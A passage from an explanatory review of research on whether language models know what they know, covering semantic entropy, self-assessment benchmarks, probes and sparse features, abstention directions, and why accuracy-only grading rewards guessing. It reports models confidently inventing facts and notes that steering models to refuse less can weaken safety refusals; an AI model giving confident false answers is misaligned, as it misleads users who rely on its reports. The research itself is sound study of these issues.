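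They also trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, before proposing an answer. This worked well on tasks like those in training and partly carried over to new ones, although the probabilities there were poorly calibrated. P(IK) rose, as it should, when the prompt included a relevant document or a hint for a maths problem. This doesn't show that the model was examining its own knowledge, since anyone would expect a question to be easier with a hint.

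The simplest method is to ask the model for a probability, as Feng and colleagues did with the prompt "Provide the probability that your guess is correct." This method can be used even when a company hides its model's token probabilities. But the stated probability is generated text, and it may not match the probabilities inside the model.

Feng and colleagues tested several of these methods as rules for abstaining on a 2023 version of ChatGPT. They counted a decision as correct if the model kept a right answer or withheld a wrong one. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions, a rule based on agreement between repeated answers got 74% of decisions right, compared with 72% for token probability, 69% for stated confidence and 63% for self-evaluation. The stated-confidence rule almost never made ChatGPT abstain, so it did about as well as a rule that always answers, and self-evaluation did worse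 than that.

The order was different on other tasks. When ChatGPT had to pick the most plausible continuation of a passage, self-evaluation scored highest of the four methods, at 70%, and token probability scored lowest, at 60%. The results therefore don't support using one method for every task.

### Semantic entropy

If a model knows when a station opened, it should give the same year every time. If it is guessing, it may give 1850, then 1862, then 1871. Several methods use this idea, and the best known is semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed in 2023. It applies the entropy formula from the previous section to the meanings of the answers, so that different wordings of the same answer don't count as disagreement. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, sets out the standard procedure:

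1. The system asks the model the same question *K* times, with some randomness in how the model picks its tokens.
2. A second model, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, compares the answers in pairs. Two answers go into the same group if each follows from the other.
3. The share of answers in group *k* gives its probability, *p*ₖ = (number of answers in group *k*) / *K*.
4. The semantic entropy is H = −Σ *p*ₖ × log₂ *p*ₖ.

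The second step requires both directions because "It opened in May 1850" implies "It opened in 1850", but the reverse is not true. With ten answers, the results could look like this:

| Groups | Calculation | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| All ten agree | 1 × 0 | 0 bits |
| Nine agree, one differs | 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 | 0.47 bits |
| Five groups of two | 5 × 0.2 × 2.322 | 2.32 bits |
| All ten differ | 10 × 0.1 × 3.322 | 3.32 bits |

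A system that abstains above 1 bit would answer in the first two cases and decline in the others. It doesn't need the right answer to any question, but somebody has to choose the threshold.

Farquhar, Kossen, Kuhn and Gal brought the method to wide attention with a 2024 paper in *Nature*. According to *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), they showed that semantic entropy detects a subset of hallucinations and also works on unseen questions. These hallucinations are arbitrary answers, which change from one sample to the next.

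Agreement among a model's answers is useful only if more agreement means the shared answer is more likely to be right. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that this is usually true of base models, which are trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. When 70% of such a model's answers to a question share a meaning, that meaning is correct about 70% of the time. This held for models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, with little difference by size. But it failed when the models reasoned step by step through maths problems before answering, and tuning that maximizes a reward tends to make models overconfident. This is a serious limitation because many of the models people use have had such tuning and reason before they answer.

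High entropy can also have causes other than ignorance. Ten answers to "Name a river in Germany" may all differ and all be correct. *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, by Ren, Wang and colleagues, introduces a benchmark of more than 3,500 questions to test whether models can distinguish ambiguity in a question from limits in their own abilities. A model should ask a clarifying question when the question is ambiguous and use a search engine or another tool when it lacks knowledge, but semantic entropy alone doesn't distinguish the two cases.

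### Cheaper and softer versions

Semantic entropy takes a lot of computation. Ten answers form 45 pairs, and checking each pair in both directions takes 90 judgements, on top of generating the answers. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) replaces simple counting with a Bayesian estimate, which needs 41% fewer answers on average for the same performance. Another approach trains a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input, to predict the semantic entropy without repeated sampling.

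In *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, Li and Du (2026) object that the result of the grouping step can depend on the order of the answers. Suppose the judging model matches answer A with B, and B with C, but not A with C. If the procedure compares each new answer with the first member of a group, starting from B puts all three in one group, so the entropy is 0. Starting from A leaves C in its own group, and the entropy is 0.92 bits.

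Li and Du therefore let each answer belong partly to several groups. They measure how similar two answers are by combining how close they are in a general-purpose map of sentence meanings with how strongly each implies the other. "It opened in 1850" and "It opened in 1851" might score 0.95 on the first measure and 0.05 on the second. The combined score is the square root of their product, about 0.22, so the method treats the answers as mostly different despite their similar wording. Li and Du report more stable estimates than earlier methods, especially with few samples.

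### Errors that never vary

None of these refinements helps if the model gives the same wrong answer every time. If all ten sampled answers are 1862 but the station opened in 1850, the entropy is 0, as it would be if all ten were correct. This could happen, for instance, if the training data repeats a common misconception.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much this matters. They took the answer that each model considered most likely, sampled 15 more, and called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers had the same meaning. They then tested whether several methods could distinguish errors from correct answers. These are the AUROCs, averaged over four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and two sets of trivia and science questions:

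| Method | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |

Semantic entropy is the best of the three on errors that vary from sample to sample and the worst on those that don't. The second result follows almost directly from the definition, because a self-consistent error has about the lowest entropy possible and so can hardly look less reliable than a correct answer. P(True) also does worse on self-consistent errors, which is more informative because its definition doesn't require it. Apparently a model that keeps giving the same wrong answer also tends to rate that answer as true.

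How common such errors are depends on the model and the questions. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that about 12% of a small Llama model's hallucinations were identical in all ten samples. Tan and colleagues compared models of different sizes and found that errors that varied between samples were much rarer in larger models, while self-consistent errors were about as common or slightly more common. If that trend continues, semantic entropy will miss a growing share of errors as models get larger.

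One possible remedy is to vary the question as well as the answer. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) distinguishes errors that disappear when someone rephrases the question from errors that recur under any phrasing. If the model answers correctly after a rephrasing that adds no hints, it had access to the fact all along. (Confusingly, this paper uses "confabulation" for the errors that recur, whereas the literature on semantic entropy uses it for the ones that vary.)

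Training can also make agreement more informative. The diversity-oriented method fine-tunes a model to vary its answers more when it is uncertain. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) describes training that rewards a model when it answers correctly and when agreement between its samples tracks correctness. Only people who can retrain the model can use these methods.

Using a second model may be the most practical way to check a model's answers. One 14-billion-parameter model consistently made the same error on some questions, and a larger model from another company consistently made that same error on only 9.6% of them. Tan and colleagues improved detection of such errors by adding evidence from a second model's activations. This works because the models make different errors, so it would presumably work less well for misconceptions that are common in all models' training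 data.

### AwarenessBench

Ideally, a system could tell whether it can answer a question before it writes an answer, so that it could decide whether to search the web or pass the question to a person. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) includes a test of this ability among its 15 tests of what it calls awareness. This knowledge-boundary test uses 453 very difficult questions, of which 198 come from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 255 from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions in many fields.

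The model answers each question in one dialogue. In a separate dialogue, it sees the question again without its earlier answer and has to say "Yes" or "No" to whether it knows how to solve it. The testers repeat this five times per question. The score is the share of cases in which the judgement matches the outcome:

score = (said yes and answered correctly + said no and answered wrongly) / all cases

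The separate dialogue matters because a model that can see its own answer may judge how convincing the answer looks. Here it can only judge the question. The scores for 11 of the 18 models, which date from 2024 and 2025, were:

| Model | Knowledge-boundary score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without reasoning | 66% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 56% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 56% |
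| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 33% |
| Qwen3-235B | 28% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 24% |

AwarenessBench lists a random baseline of about 20% for this test, which makes these scores look better than they are. Answering "Yes" or "No" by coin flip would match the outcome half the time, and 13 of the 18 models scored below 50%. Given how hard the questions are, the most likely explanation is that these models said "Yes" to many that they then got wrong.

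The score is also hard to interpret because it depends on how many questions the model gets right. A model that answers 30% of the questions correctly would score 30% by always saying "Yes" and 70% by always saying "No", and the 70% would beat every model in the test. A model could therefore raise its score by learning more science, or by saying "No" more often regardless of the question, without getting better at telling which questions it can answer.

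The differences between models are difficult to explain. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, scored 20 points above DeepSeek-V3, and GPT-5 Thinking scored 23 points above GPT-5 Chat. But Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 10 points lower with reasoning than without. Reasoning models may be better at judging which problems they can solve, or they may just solve more of the problems for which they output "Yes". Comparing each model's accuracy after "Yes" with its accuracy after "No" would help separate these explanations. The wording of the question could also matter, since someone can know how to solve a problem and still make a mistake.

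### Self-knowledge or question difficulty?

A model might correctly predict that it can name the capital of France but not the mayor of a small town in 1911. Its prediction may depend on whether it can retrieve each answer, or it may have learned that capitals are easy and obscure mayors are hard for nearly everyone. On most questions, both would lead to the same predictions.

One way to test whether a model has real access to its own state is to compare its judgments with another model's. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) argues that a model with such access should do better than another model that has the same outside information. In its experiment, a model writes a sentence and then judges whether its temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are, was high or low. Other models make the same judgment from the prompt and the sentence.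 If they do equally well, the first model's report could rest on the text alone.

*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) applies this comparison to right and wrong answers. The researchers fine-tuned two models with about 70 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, to predict whether their own and each other's MMLU answers were correct. Neither model had an advantage in predicting its own correctness. Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did, so the predictor's strength mattered more than whether it was judging itself.

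*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports something similar for behaviour in general. Models given a record of their own past behaviour predicted their future behaviour with an average correlation of 0.19, while an outside model given the same record reached 0.28. However, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own answers helped others predict its behaviour more than explanations written by different models did. Neither result is about whether an answer is correct, so a model could conceivably have some access to its reasons but none to the limits of its knowledge.

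Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, suspected that the usual comparison hides models' self-knowledge. They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and found that any two of them were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths problems. With that much overlap, a model can often predict whether another will answer correctly by judging whether it could do so itself.

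Researchers trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. The probes used activations recorded while either that model or another one read the question. Across all questions, a model's own activations gave no reliable advantage. The researchers then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. Among these, a model's own activations gave better predictions on factual questions, for all three models and on all three datasets, but gave no advantage on maths problems.

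This pattern makes sense because whether a model has stored a particular fact depends on its own training, while the difficulty of a maths problem depends mostly on the problem. But the advantage was only about 5% of the gap between the other model's AUROC and a perfect score, which would raise an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.62.

Part of the result may also come from how the researchers selected the questions. When two models disagree, any sign that one will succeed is a sign that the other will fail, so a probe on the wrong model's activations can be pushed toward the wrong prediction. Even then, the activations must contain something specific to each model, so the result is still evidence that the probes detect more than how hard a question is. But it doesn't show that the models can report this information when asked.

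Ashuach and colleagues also reduced the questions to their names and nouns. Much of the ability to predict correctness on factual questions remained, which suggests that a large part of it comes from how familiar the topic is.

The format of the questions can also make a model seem better at judging its own knowledge than it is. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, a post on the forum LessWrong, converted short factual questions to multiple choice and multiple-choice science questions to short answer. Several models that could not judge whether they knew the answers to the factual questions could do so once the right answer was among the options. They seemed to rely on recognizing the right answer, so a good result on a multiple-choice test may not carry over to questions without options.

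An accurate estimate of a question's difficulty would prevent many errors, so a user who only wants to know whether to trust an answer may not care which explanation is right. But the estimate would fail where a model's knowledge differs from that of other models. If a hospital trains a model on its internal guidelines, an estimate based on what other models know would flag questions that this model can answer. The opposite error would occur if an older model were asked about last month's election. The estimate would rate the question as easy because anyone who has read the news can answer it, but the model was trained before the election.

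## What happens inside a language model when it does not know?

Answers alone rarely show whether a model is drawing on its own knowledge or on a general sense of which questions are hard. Researchers therefore also study activations, the numbers a model computes between reading a question and writing its answer. Anyone with the model's weights can record these numbers or change them partway through the computation.

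Probes are small classifiers that read a model's activations. A probe usually multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results, which measures how far the activations extend in one direction. Training a probe requires labelled examples, such as answers marked right or wrong.

Sparse features require no labels. A separate network, called a sparse autoencoder, learns to rebuild the activations from a long list of directions *d*, using only a few at a time:

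activations ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + *a*₃*d*₃ + …

For any given word, nearly all the strengths *a* are zero. Researchers can often give a direction a plain name, such as "Texas", by looking at which texts make it active.

Finding information in a model's activations doesn't show that the model uses it. A warm bonnet indicates that a car's engine has been running, but cooling the bonnet won't stop the car. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers add a multiple of a direction to the activations (called steering) or remove the direction, and check whether the output changes. They also try random directions, because a large enough change in any direction can disturb the output.

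### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. For each sparse feature, they then calculated

separation = share of known entities that activate it − share of unknown entities that activate it

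A feature that is active for 80% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.75. For an "unknown" feature, the score is the share of unknown names minus the share of known ones. To avoid features that work for only one type of entity, such as films, they ranked features by their lowest score across the four types and chose those at the top.

The best features were in the middle layers. One was active for "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another, an "unknown" feature, was active for "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The "unknown" features were also more active for the titles of songs released after the models' training data ended.

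Ferrando and colleagues then asked the chat version of the smallest model 100 questions about unknown entities. The model already declined to answer some of them, and switching on the "unknown" feature made it decline almost all. Switching on this feature also made it decline to answer a question about a famous basketball player. Switching on the "known" feature made refusals slightly less common and led the model to invent facts about a non-existent player called Wilson Brown.

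These pushes were about twice as large as the activations themselves, so they don't show what the feature does at its normal strength. In a more informative test, the researchers altered the weights so that no part of the model could write anything along the "unknown" direction, and refusals became much rarer. The model therefore seems to rely on this direction when it declines to answer. The effects were similar but weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B.

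The features came from the base model, which had not been trained to decline questions. Fine-tuning apparently linked refusal to a distinction the model had already learned. The "unknown" feature also interferes with recall. Components called attention heads copy information from one word's position to another, and some of them retrieve facts from the position of a name. Switching on the "unknown" feature reduced these heads' attention to the name, even when the model knew the entity.

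The same features had much less influence on the model's reports about its own knowledge. When Ferrando and colleagues asked the model whether it was sure it knew an entity, it tended towards "Yes" even for unknown ones. Steering the features shifted the balance between "Yes" and "No" in the expected direction, but only slightly.

### The default "can't answer" circuit

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. They built a more readable stand-in for the model out of 30 million features, traced which features contributed to a given word of an answer, and checked the traces by changing features in the real model.

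One test question was which sport Michael Batkin plays. Completing a sentence outside a conversation, the model wrote that Batkin plays pickleball, a reasonable guess for a system trained to continue text plausibly. When asked in a conversation, it apologized and wrote that it had no record of such a person.

Tracing this apology led to a group of "can't answer" features. Features that respond to the conversation format activate them directly, so the pathway to refusal is on by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this pathway and also seem to be on by default for any name. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features specific to him activate "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group. The model then answers "Basketball".

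The circuit can fail when a name is familiar but the required fact is missing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the default adds 5 points towards refusing, and that familiarity subtracts 9 for Jordan, 0 for Batkin and 6 for a well-known scientist. The model answers whenever the total is below zero. The scientist's total is 5 − 6 = −1, so the model will answer a question about the scientist whether or not it has learned the fact.

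Lindsey and colleagues found a real case of this. They asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, and the model named a famous one that he did not write. Several "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features enough, the model declined to answer. The model also declined, without intervention, when asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors. It invented an answer about Batson when the researchers activated the "known answer" features.

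This explains how a model can invent an answer about a familiar subject, but the traced circuit is incomplete. Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model refuse the Jordan question, and the interventions that worked had to be much stronger than normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their traces gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even those traces captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. Each trace takes a few hours of human work for a prompt of a few dozen words, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025).

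Lindsey and colleagues leave open whether the circuit reflects real self-knowledge or a guess based on familiarity. The Karpathy case suggests a guess, because if the circuit had checked whether the model could recall a paper by Karpathy, the check should have failed.

### Ambiguous, unknown and harmful questions

Models also decline questions for reasons unrelated to unfamiliar names. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, compared three reasons: the question is ambiguous, the model lacks the knowledge, or the request is harmful. They wrote pairs of questions that differed only in the relevant part:

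| Reason to decline | Should decline | Should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | When did the film *Casino Royale* come out? | When did the 2006 film *Casino Royale* come out? |
| Missing knowledge | Who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie*? (invented) | Who wrote the novel *Pride and Prejudice*? |
| Harm | How to pick a front-door lock | How to draft a weekly meal plan |

For each reason, they calculated an abstention direction by averaging the activations over 64 questions of each kind and subtracting one average from the other. Adding this direction in the middle layers generally made the model decline more often, and subtracting it made the model decline less often. Random directions had no clear effect. Directions calculated from unrelated sets of questions worked less well, probably because such sets also differ in subject and style.

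One question was about "the bill" introduced to the Pledge of Allegiance, without specifying which bill. The model confidently gave the date 1940. After the researchers added the ambiguity direction, it asked which bill the user meant. But adding a direction also made the model decline more questions that it should have answered, so steering made it more cautious but no better at distinguishing questions it should answer from those it should not.

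The three kinds of abstention share part of a mechanism. Steering with the harm direction or the missing-knowledge direction affected all three. Subtracting the ambiguity direction also reduced abstention on unknown entities but hardly changed refusals of harmful requests. In one case, subtracting the harm direction made the model invent an actress when asked about a made-up film character.

The overlap between the directions is small. A cosine of 1 means two directions are identical, and 0 means they are at right angles. The cosine was 0.19 for missing knowledge and harm, 0.16 for missing knowledge and ambiguity, and 0.09 for ambiguity and harm. Random directions in a space of this size typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so the overlap is probably not due to chance. At a cosine of 0.19, a push of 16 units along one direction is also a push of about 3 units along the other,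 which could explain some of the side effects.

Itai and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Son and colleagues that found more overlap. In that study, refusals based on missing knowledge and refusals based on safety shared one dominant component. A developer who steers a model to decline fewer harmless questions may therefore also weaken its safety refusals. Itai and colleagues tested only two small models, Qwen3-4B (the source of the main results) and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Their test questions came from the same procedure as the questions that defined the directions.

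### Probes compared with self-assessment

A model's activations can contain information about an error that the model does not use or report. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli, 2026) distinguishes information a system contains, information that influences which conclusions it keeps, and information available when it assesses itself. As evidence that these differ, the paper cites a comparison in which a probe scored 0.85 at detecting a model's errors and the model's own assessment scored 0.74.

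The comparison comes from *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024). The scores are AUROCs for telling right answers from wrong ones, measured on Mistral-7b-Instruct's answers to trivia questions from TriviaQA. The researchers found that the probe's performance depends on which word it reads. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the activations at "Hartford" are more informative than those at the end of the sentence.

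| Method | Mistral, trivia | Mistral, maths | Llama 3 8B, trivia | Llama 3 8B, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe at the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Lowest logit in the exact answer | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Self-assessment, P(True) | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.59 |

Both models were instruction-tuned. On trivia, a probe using only the question did slightly better than the model's assessment of its finished answer. However, the comparison favours the probes because they were trained on labelled right and wrong answers to the same kind of question, while the model received no such training for its self-assessment. Part of the gap may therefore reflect what the probe learned about TriviaQA rather than information missing from the model's self-assessment.

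Orgad and colleagues tested this by training probes on each of ten datasets and applying them to the others. Most of the probes did better than chance, but they rarely beat the lowest-logit method, which needs no training. Since that method scores 0.75 on trivia, a probe trained on an unrelated task would usually lose almost all of its lead over self-assessment. Probes transferred better between tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several skill-specific signals of truthfulness and no universal one.

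In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) reported a geometric version of the same result. In two small models, the directions that separated right from wrong answers on science questions, biology questions and questions about common misconceptions were almost at right angles to one another. The paper is now titled *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, which is a reason for particular caution about its original claim that activations contain much more information than the output does.

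Other results do suggest that models leave some information unused. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose among them. Accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points on some groups of questions, including those where the model usually gave the same wrong answer and only occasionally the right one. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer identified the right answer in 74% of the cases that a model had got wrong, compared with about 2% for guessing.

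A model can also use information about its confidence that it cannot report well. Agolli cites work by Kumaran and colleagues, who measured a model's confidence from its token probabilities. When confidence was low, the model readily changed its answer after contrary advice, but above a sharp threshold it resisted. The same group later found that internal representations of confidence help cause models to abstain from answering. By contrast, Wang and colleagues found that the confidence models express in words does not guide their decisions to abstain. When researchers plant a concept in a model's activations and then ask the model about it, its reports are also usually unreliable.

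### Unsolvable maths problems

Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps, which gives them more opportunity to notice that a question has no answer. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested five such models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on maths problems made unsolvable, for instance by deleting a necessary fact. One problem required evaluating an expression containing the undefined symbol ⊗. The researchers instructed the models to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information.

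The models did so for 17% to 54% of the unsolvable problems, and only one exceeded half. In some failures, the model invented the missing information, such as a $9.99 handling charge. In others, it kept returning to the same difficulty until it reached the 10,000-token limit.

Probes became better at distinguishing solvable from unsolvable problems as the reasoning went on, and most were over 80% accurate by the end. When the researchers interrupted the models partway through and demanded an answer, the models could correctly say "I don't know" in more than half of the runs that had gone in circles. The models could also often explain what was wrong with a problem, but this is weaker evidence because the researchers had asked them why it was unanswerable.

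"Err knowingly" may be too strong. When interrupted, the models gave "I don't know" a lower probability in runs that failed than in runs that correctly ended in abstention. This suggests that the failed runs often contained only a weak signal to abstain, rather than a firm conclusion that the model ignored.

The signal was still useful. Liu and colleagues built a system that monitors the activations during reasoning and encourages the model to abstain when they indicate an unsolvable problem. Abstention rose from 17% to 61% in the weakest model and from 54% to 78% in the strongest, while accuracy on solvable problems fell by no more than 2.5 percentage points.

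### What does a probe detect?

A probe that predicts a model's errors may have learned only which questions are hard, and so may a model that predicts its own errors. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) estimated how much of the reported success comes from clues in the question. It found strong clues in many benchmarks, and the model's own state contributed substantially less once the analysis controlled for them.

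One answer to this objection comes from Ashuach and colleagues, who found that a model's own activations had a small advantage on factual questions where two models disagreed. The advantage first appears in the early to middle layers and grows in later ones, as one would expect if the probe were detecting whether the model had retrieved a stored fact. They found no consistent advantage on maths problems at any depth.

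Comparing answers to the same question also removes the effect of its difficulty. Orgad and colleagues had a probe choose among 30 answers to one question, so difficulty cannot explain the improvement. The probe could still have been responding to the answers themselves, for example by choosing names that sound right for the subject.

To rule that out, researchers need to compare the probe with a system that reads only the text. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) made this comparison on a model that passes its activations through the same layers several times. After 48 tokens of reasoning, before the model had stated any answer, a probe predicted with an AUROC of 0.76 whether the eventual answer would be right. Simple properties of the text gave 0.52, and a classifier based on the words gave 0.64. But a fine-tuned language model predicted better from the same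 text than either of these, and across questions the probe did not beat every text-only system. Some of the probe's signal remained when the comparison was between two answers to the same question.

The study of unsolvable problems needs a comparison of this kind because its probes use activations from the models' written reasoning. That reasoning sometimes states outright that information is missing, so a program given only the text might have done as well as the probes.

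Activations may also contain little sign of an error if the model has learned something false. Chi and colleagues, cited by Ashuach and colleagues, found that a model's internal state looks the same when it recalls incorrect knowledge as when it recalls a correct fact. Orgad and colleagues found a similar pattern in Mistral-7b-Instruct. Their probes had an AUROC of 0.84 at identifying questions to which the model gave many different answers, but only 0.67 for those to which it kept giving the same wrong answer. If a model has learned the wrong opening year for a station, the name is familiar and recall succeeds, so a probe that detects failed recall would classify the answer as correct.

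## Why do language models guess when they could say they do not know?

A language model may answer a question even when its activations contain a sign that it lacks the fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn.

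The same four researchers, from OpenAI and the Georgia Institute of Technology, developed their explanation in *Nature* in April 2026. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) traces guesses like these to two stages of a model's development. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, which produces errors even if the text contains none. Post-training, which turns the model into an assistant, could remove many of these errors. But developers compare models on tests that give full marks for a lucky guess and nothing for "I don't know".

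### Writing valid text and recognizing it

The first part of the argument shows that writing valid text is at least as hard as telling valid text from errors. Take a set of plausible texts and divide it into valid texts, V, and errors, E. A pretrained model gives every text a probability, so it can also serve as a classifier: call a text valid if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. Kalai and colleagues imagine testing this classifier on a mixture. Half comes from the training distribution, which they assume contains no errors, and half consists of errors picked at random. Theorem 1 of the article states that

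model's error rate ≥ 2 × classifier's error rate − |V|/|E| − *δ*

The proof treats the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. If the classifier accepts an error, the model has given that text a probability above 1/|E|. The text makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test mixture, so the model's probability of producing it is more than twice what it adds to the classifier's error rate. If the classifier rejects valid texts, the model has given each of them a low probability. A calibrated model still gives its low-probability texts the correct total probability, but the valid ones can account for at most |V|/|E| of that total, so the rest must go to errors.

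The term *δ* measures the model's miscalibration as the difference between how often the model produces texts above the cutoff and how often they occur in the training distribution. Pretraining pushes *δ* towards zero because, if the two frequencies differed, scaling the model's probabilities for all those texts up or down together would reduce the training loss. *δ* does not measure whether the confidence the model states is accurate.

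Suppose a model has to state the birthday of someone who does not appear in its training data. Only one of the 365 possible statements is valid, and the model gives each a probability of 1/365. That is just below the cutoff of 1/364, so the classifier rejects all of them, including the valid one. The valid statement makes up half of the test, so the classifier's error rate is 50%. No statement is above the cutoff, so *δ* is zero. The theorem therefore implies that the model's error rate is at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%. The actual rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

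A classifier can also fail because the model is badly suited to the task. Trigram models, which were common in the 1980s, predicted each word from the previous two. "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" both end in "out of", so a trigram model cannot tell whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. Kalai and colleagues prove that it must be wrong at least half the time on this pair. They give a similar explanation for mistakes in counting letters, since language models process tokens and not letters. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered that "DEEPSEEK" contains two or three Ds.

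### Facts that appear once

For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the argument leads to a limit that depends on a simple count:

hallucination rate ≳ share of training facts that appear exactly once

If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthdays. Capital cities appear many times, so their minimum error rate is close to zero, and models rarely get them wrong.

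The share of facts seen only once estimates how much the model has not seen at all, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. It does not mean that models forget whatever they have seen only once. Suppose the training data mentions birthdays 1,000 times, with 800 mentions concerning 40 celebrities and 200 concerning people who each appear once. If we remove one mention at random, there is a 20% chance that it was the only one for that person, leaving that birthday out of the remaining data. By the same reasoning, about one in five further mentions should concern someone new.

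The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, uses the fact that training cannot depend on an answer that is missing from the data, so the missing answers can be treated as if they were drawn at random after training. The supplement also describes a calibrated model that memorizes every answer it has seen and, for every other question, spreads its probability evenly over the possible answers. It errs only on unseen facts, and its error rate is close to the lower limit, so the limit can hardly be raised.

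The exact theorem subtracts several terms from the share of facts seen once, *s*. With a probability of at least 99%,

hallucination rate ≥ *s* − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

where *N* is the number of training examples and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, 364 for birthdays. If *s* is 20% and *δ* is zero, the guaranteed rate is about 8% with a million examples and 18% with 100 million.

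In this simplified setting, every answer is random and independent of the others, each answer can be written only one way, the training data contains no errors, and each question is as common in use as in training. Kalai and colleagues expect more hallucinations if the data contains errors, if facts can be written in several ways or if the questions differ from those in training. Real facts probably lead to fewer hallucinations than random ones, because many are partly predictable. A person's name, for example, is a clue to where they were born. The article cites a 2026 study by Miao and Kearns that largely confirmed the relationship between hallucination, calibration and facts that appear once in the training data.

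Invented book and article references don't fit this explanation. Publications tend to be mentioned many times, on web pages, in CVs and in other papers' references, so few should appear only once in the training data, yet models have invented many references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. The share of facts that appear only once is therefore a lower limit on how often models invent facts, and the actual rate may be much higher.

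### Right-or-wrong grading

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. If a model's answer has a 20% chance of being correct, guessing earns 0.2 points on average, while abstaining earns 0. Guessing scores higher on average whenever the chance of being correct is above zero.

Ranking models by accuracy alone can be misleading. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and gave no answer to 2.6%. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and gave no answer to 63.2%. The o4-mini model ranks higher on accuracy, although it made almost four times as many errors.

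Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential evaluations and found that only WildBench, which uses real user chats, gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even under its grading instructions, "I don't know" could score 3 or 4 points out of 10 as an unhelpful answer, while a fair answer containing hallucinations could score 5 or 6.

The classic remedy is to deduct points for errors. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0 and an error −*L*. If the model's answer has a probability *p* of being right, answering pays on average when

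*p* − (1 − *p*) × *L* > 0, which is the same as *p* > *L*/(1 + *L*)

This is Chow's rule with different units. Compared with a correct answer, an abstention costs 1 point and an error costs 1 + *L*. The table shows how the penalty affects a model that is 60% confident:

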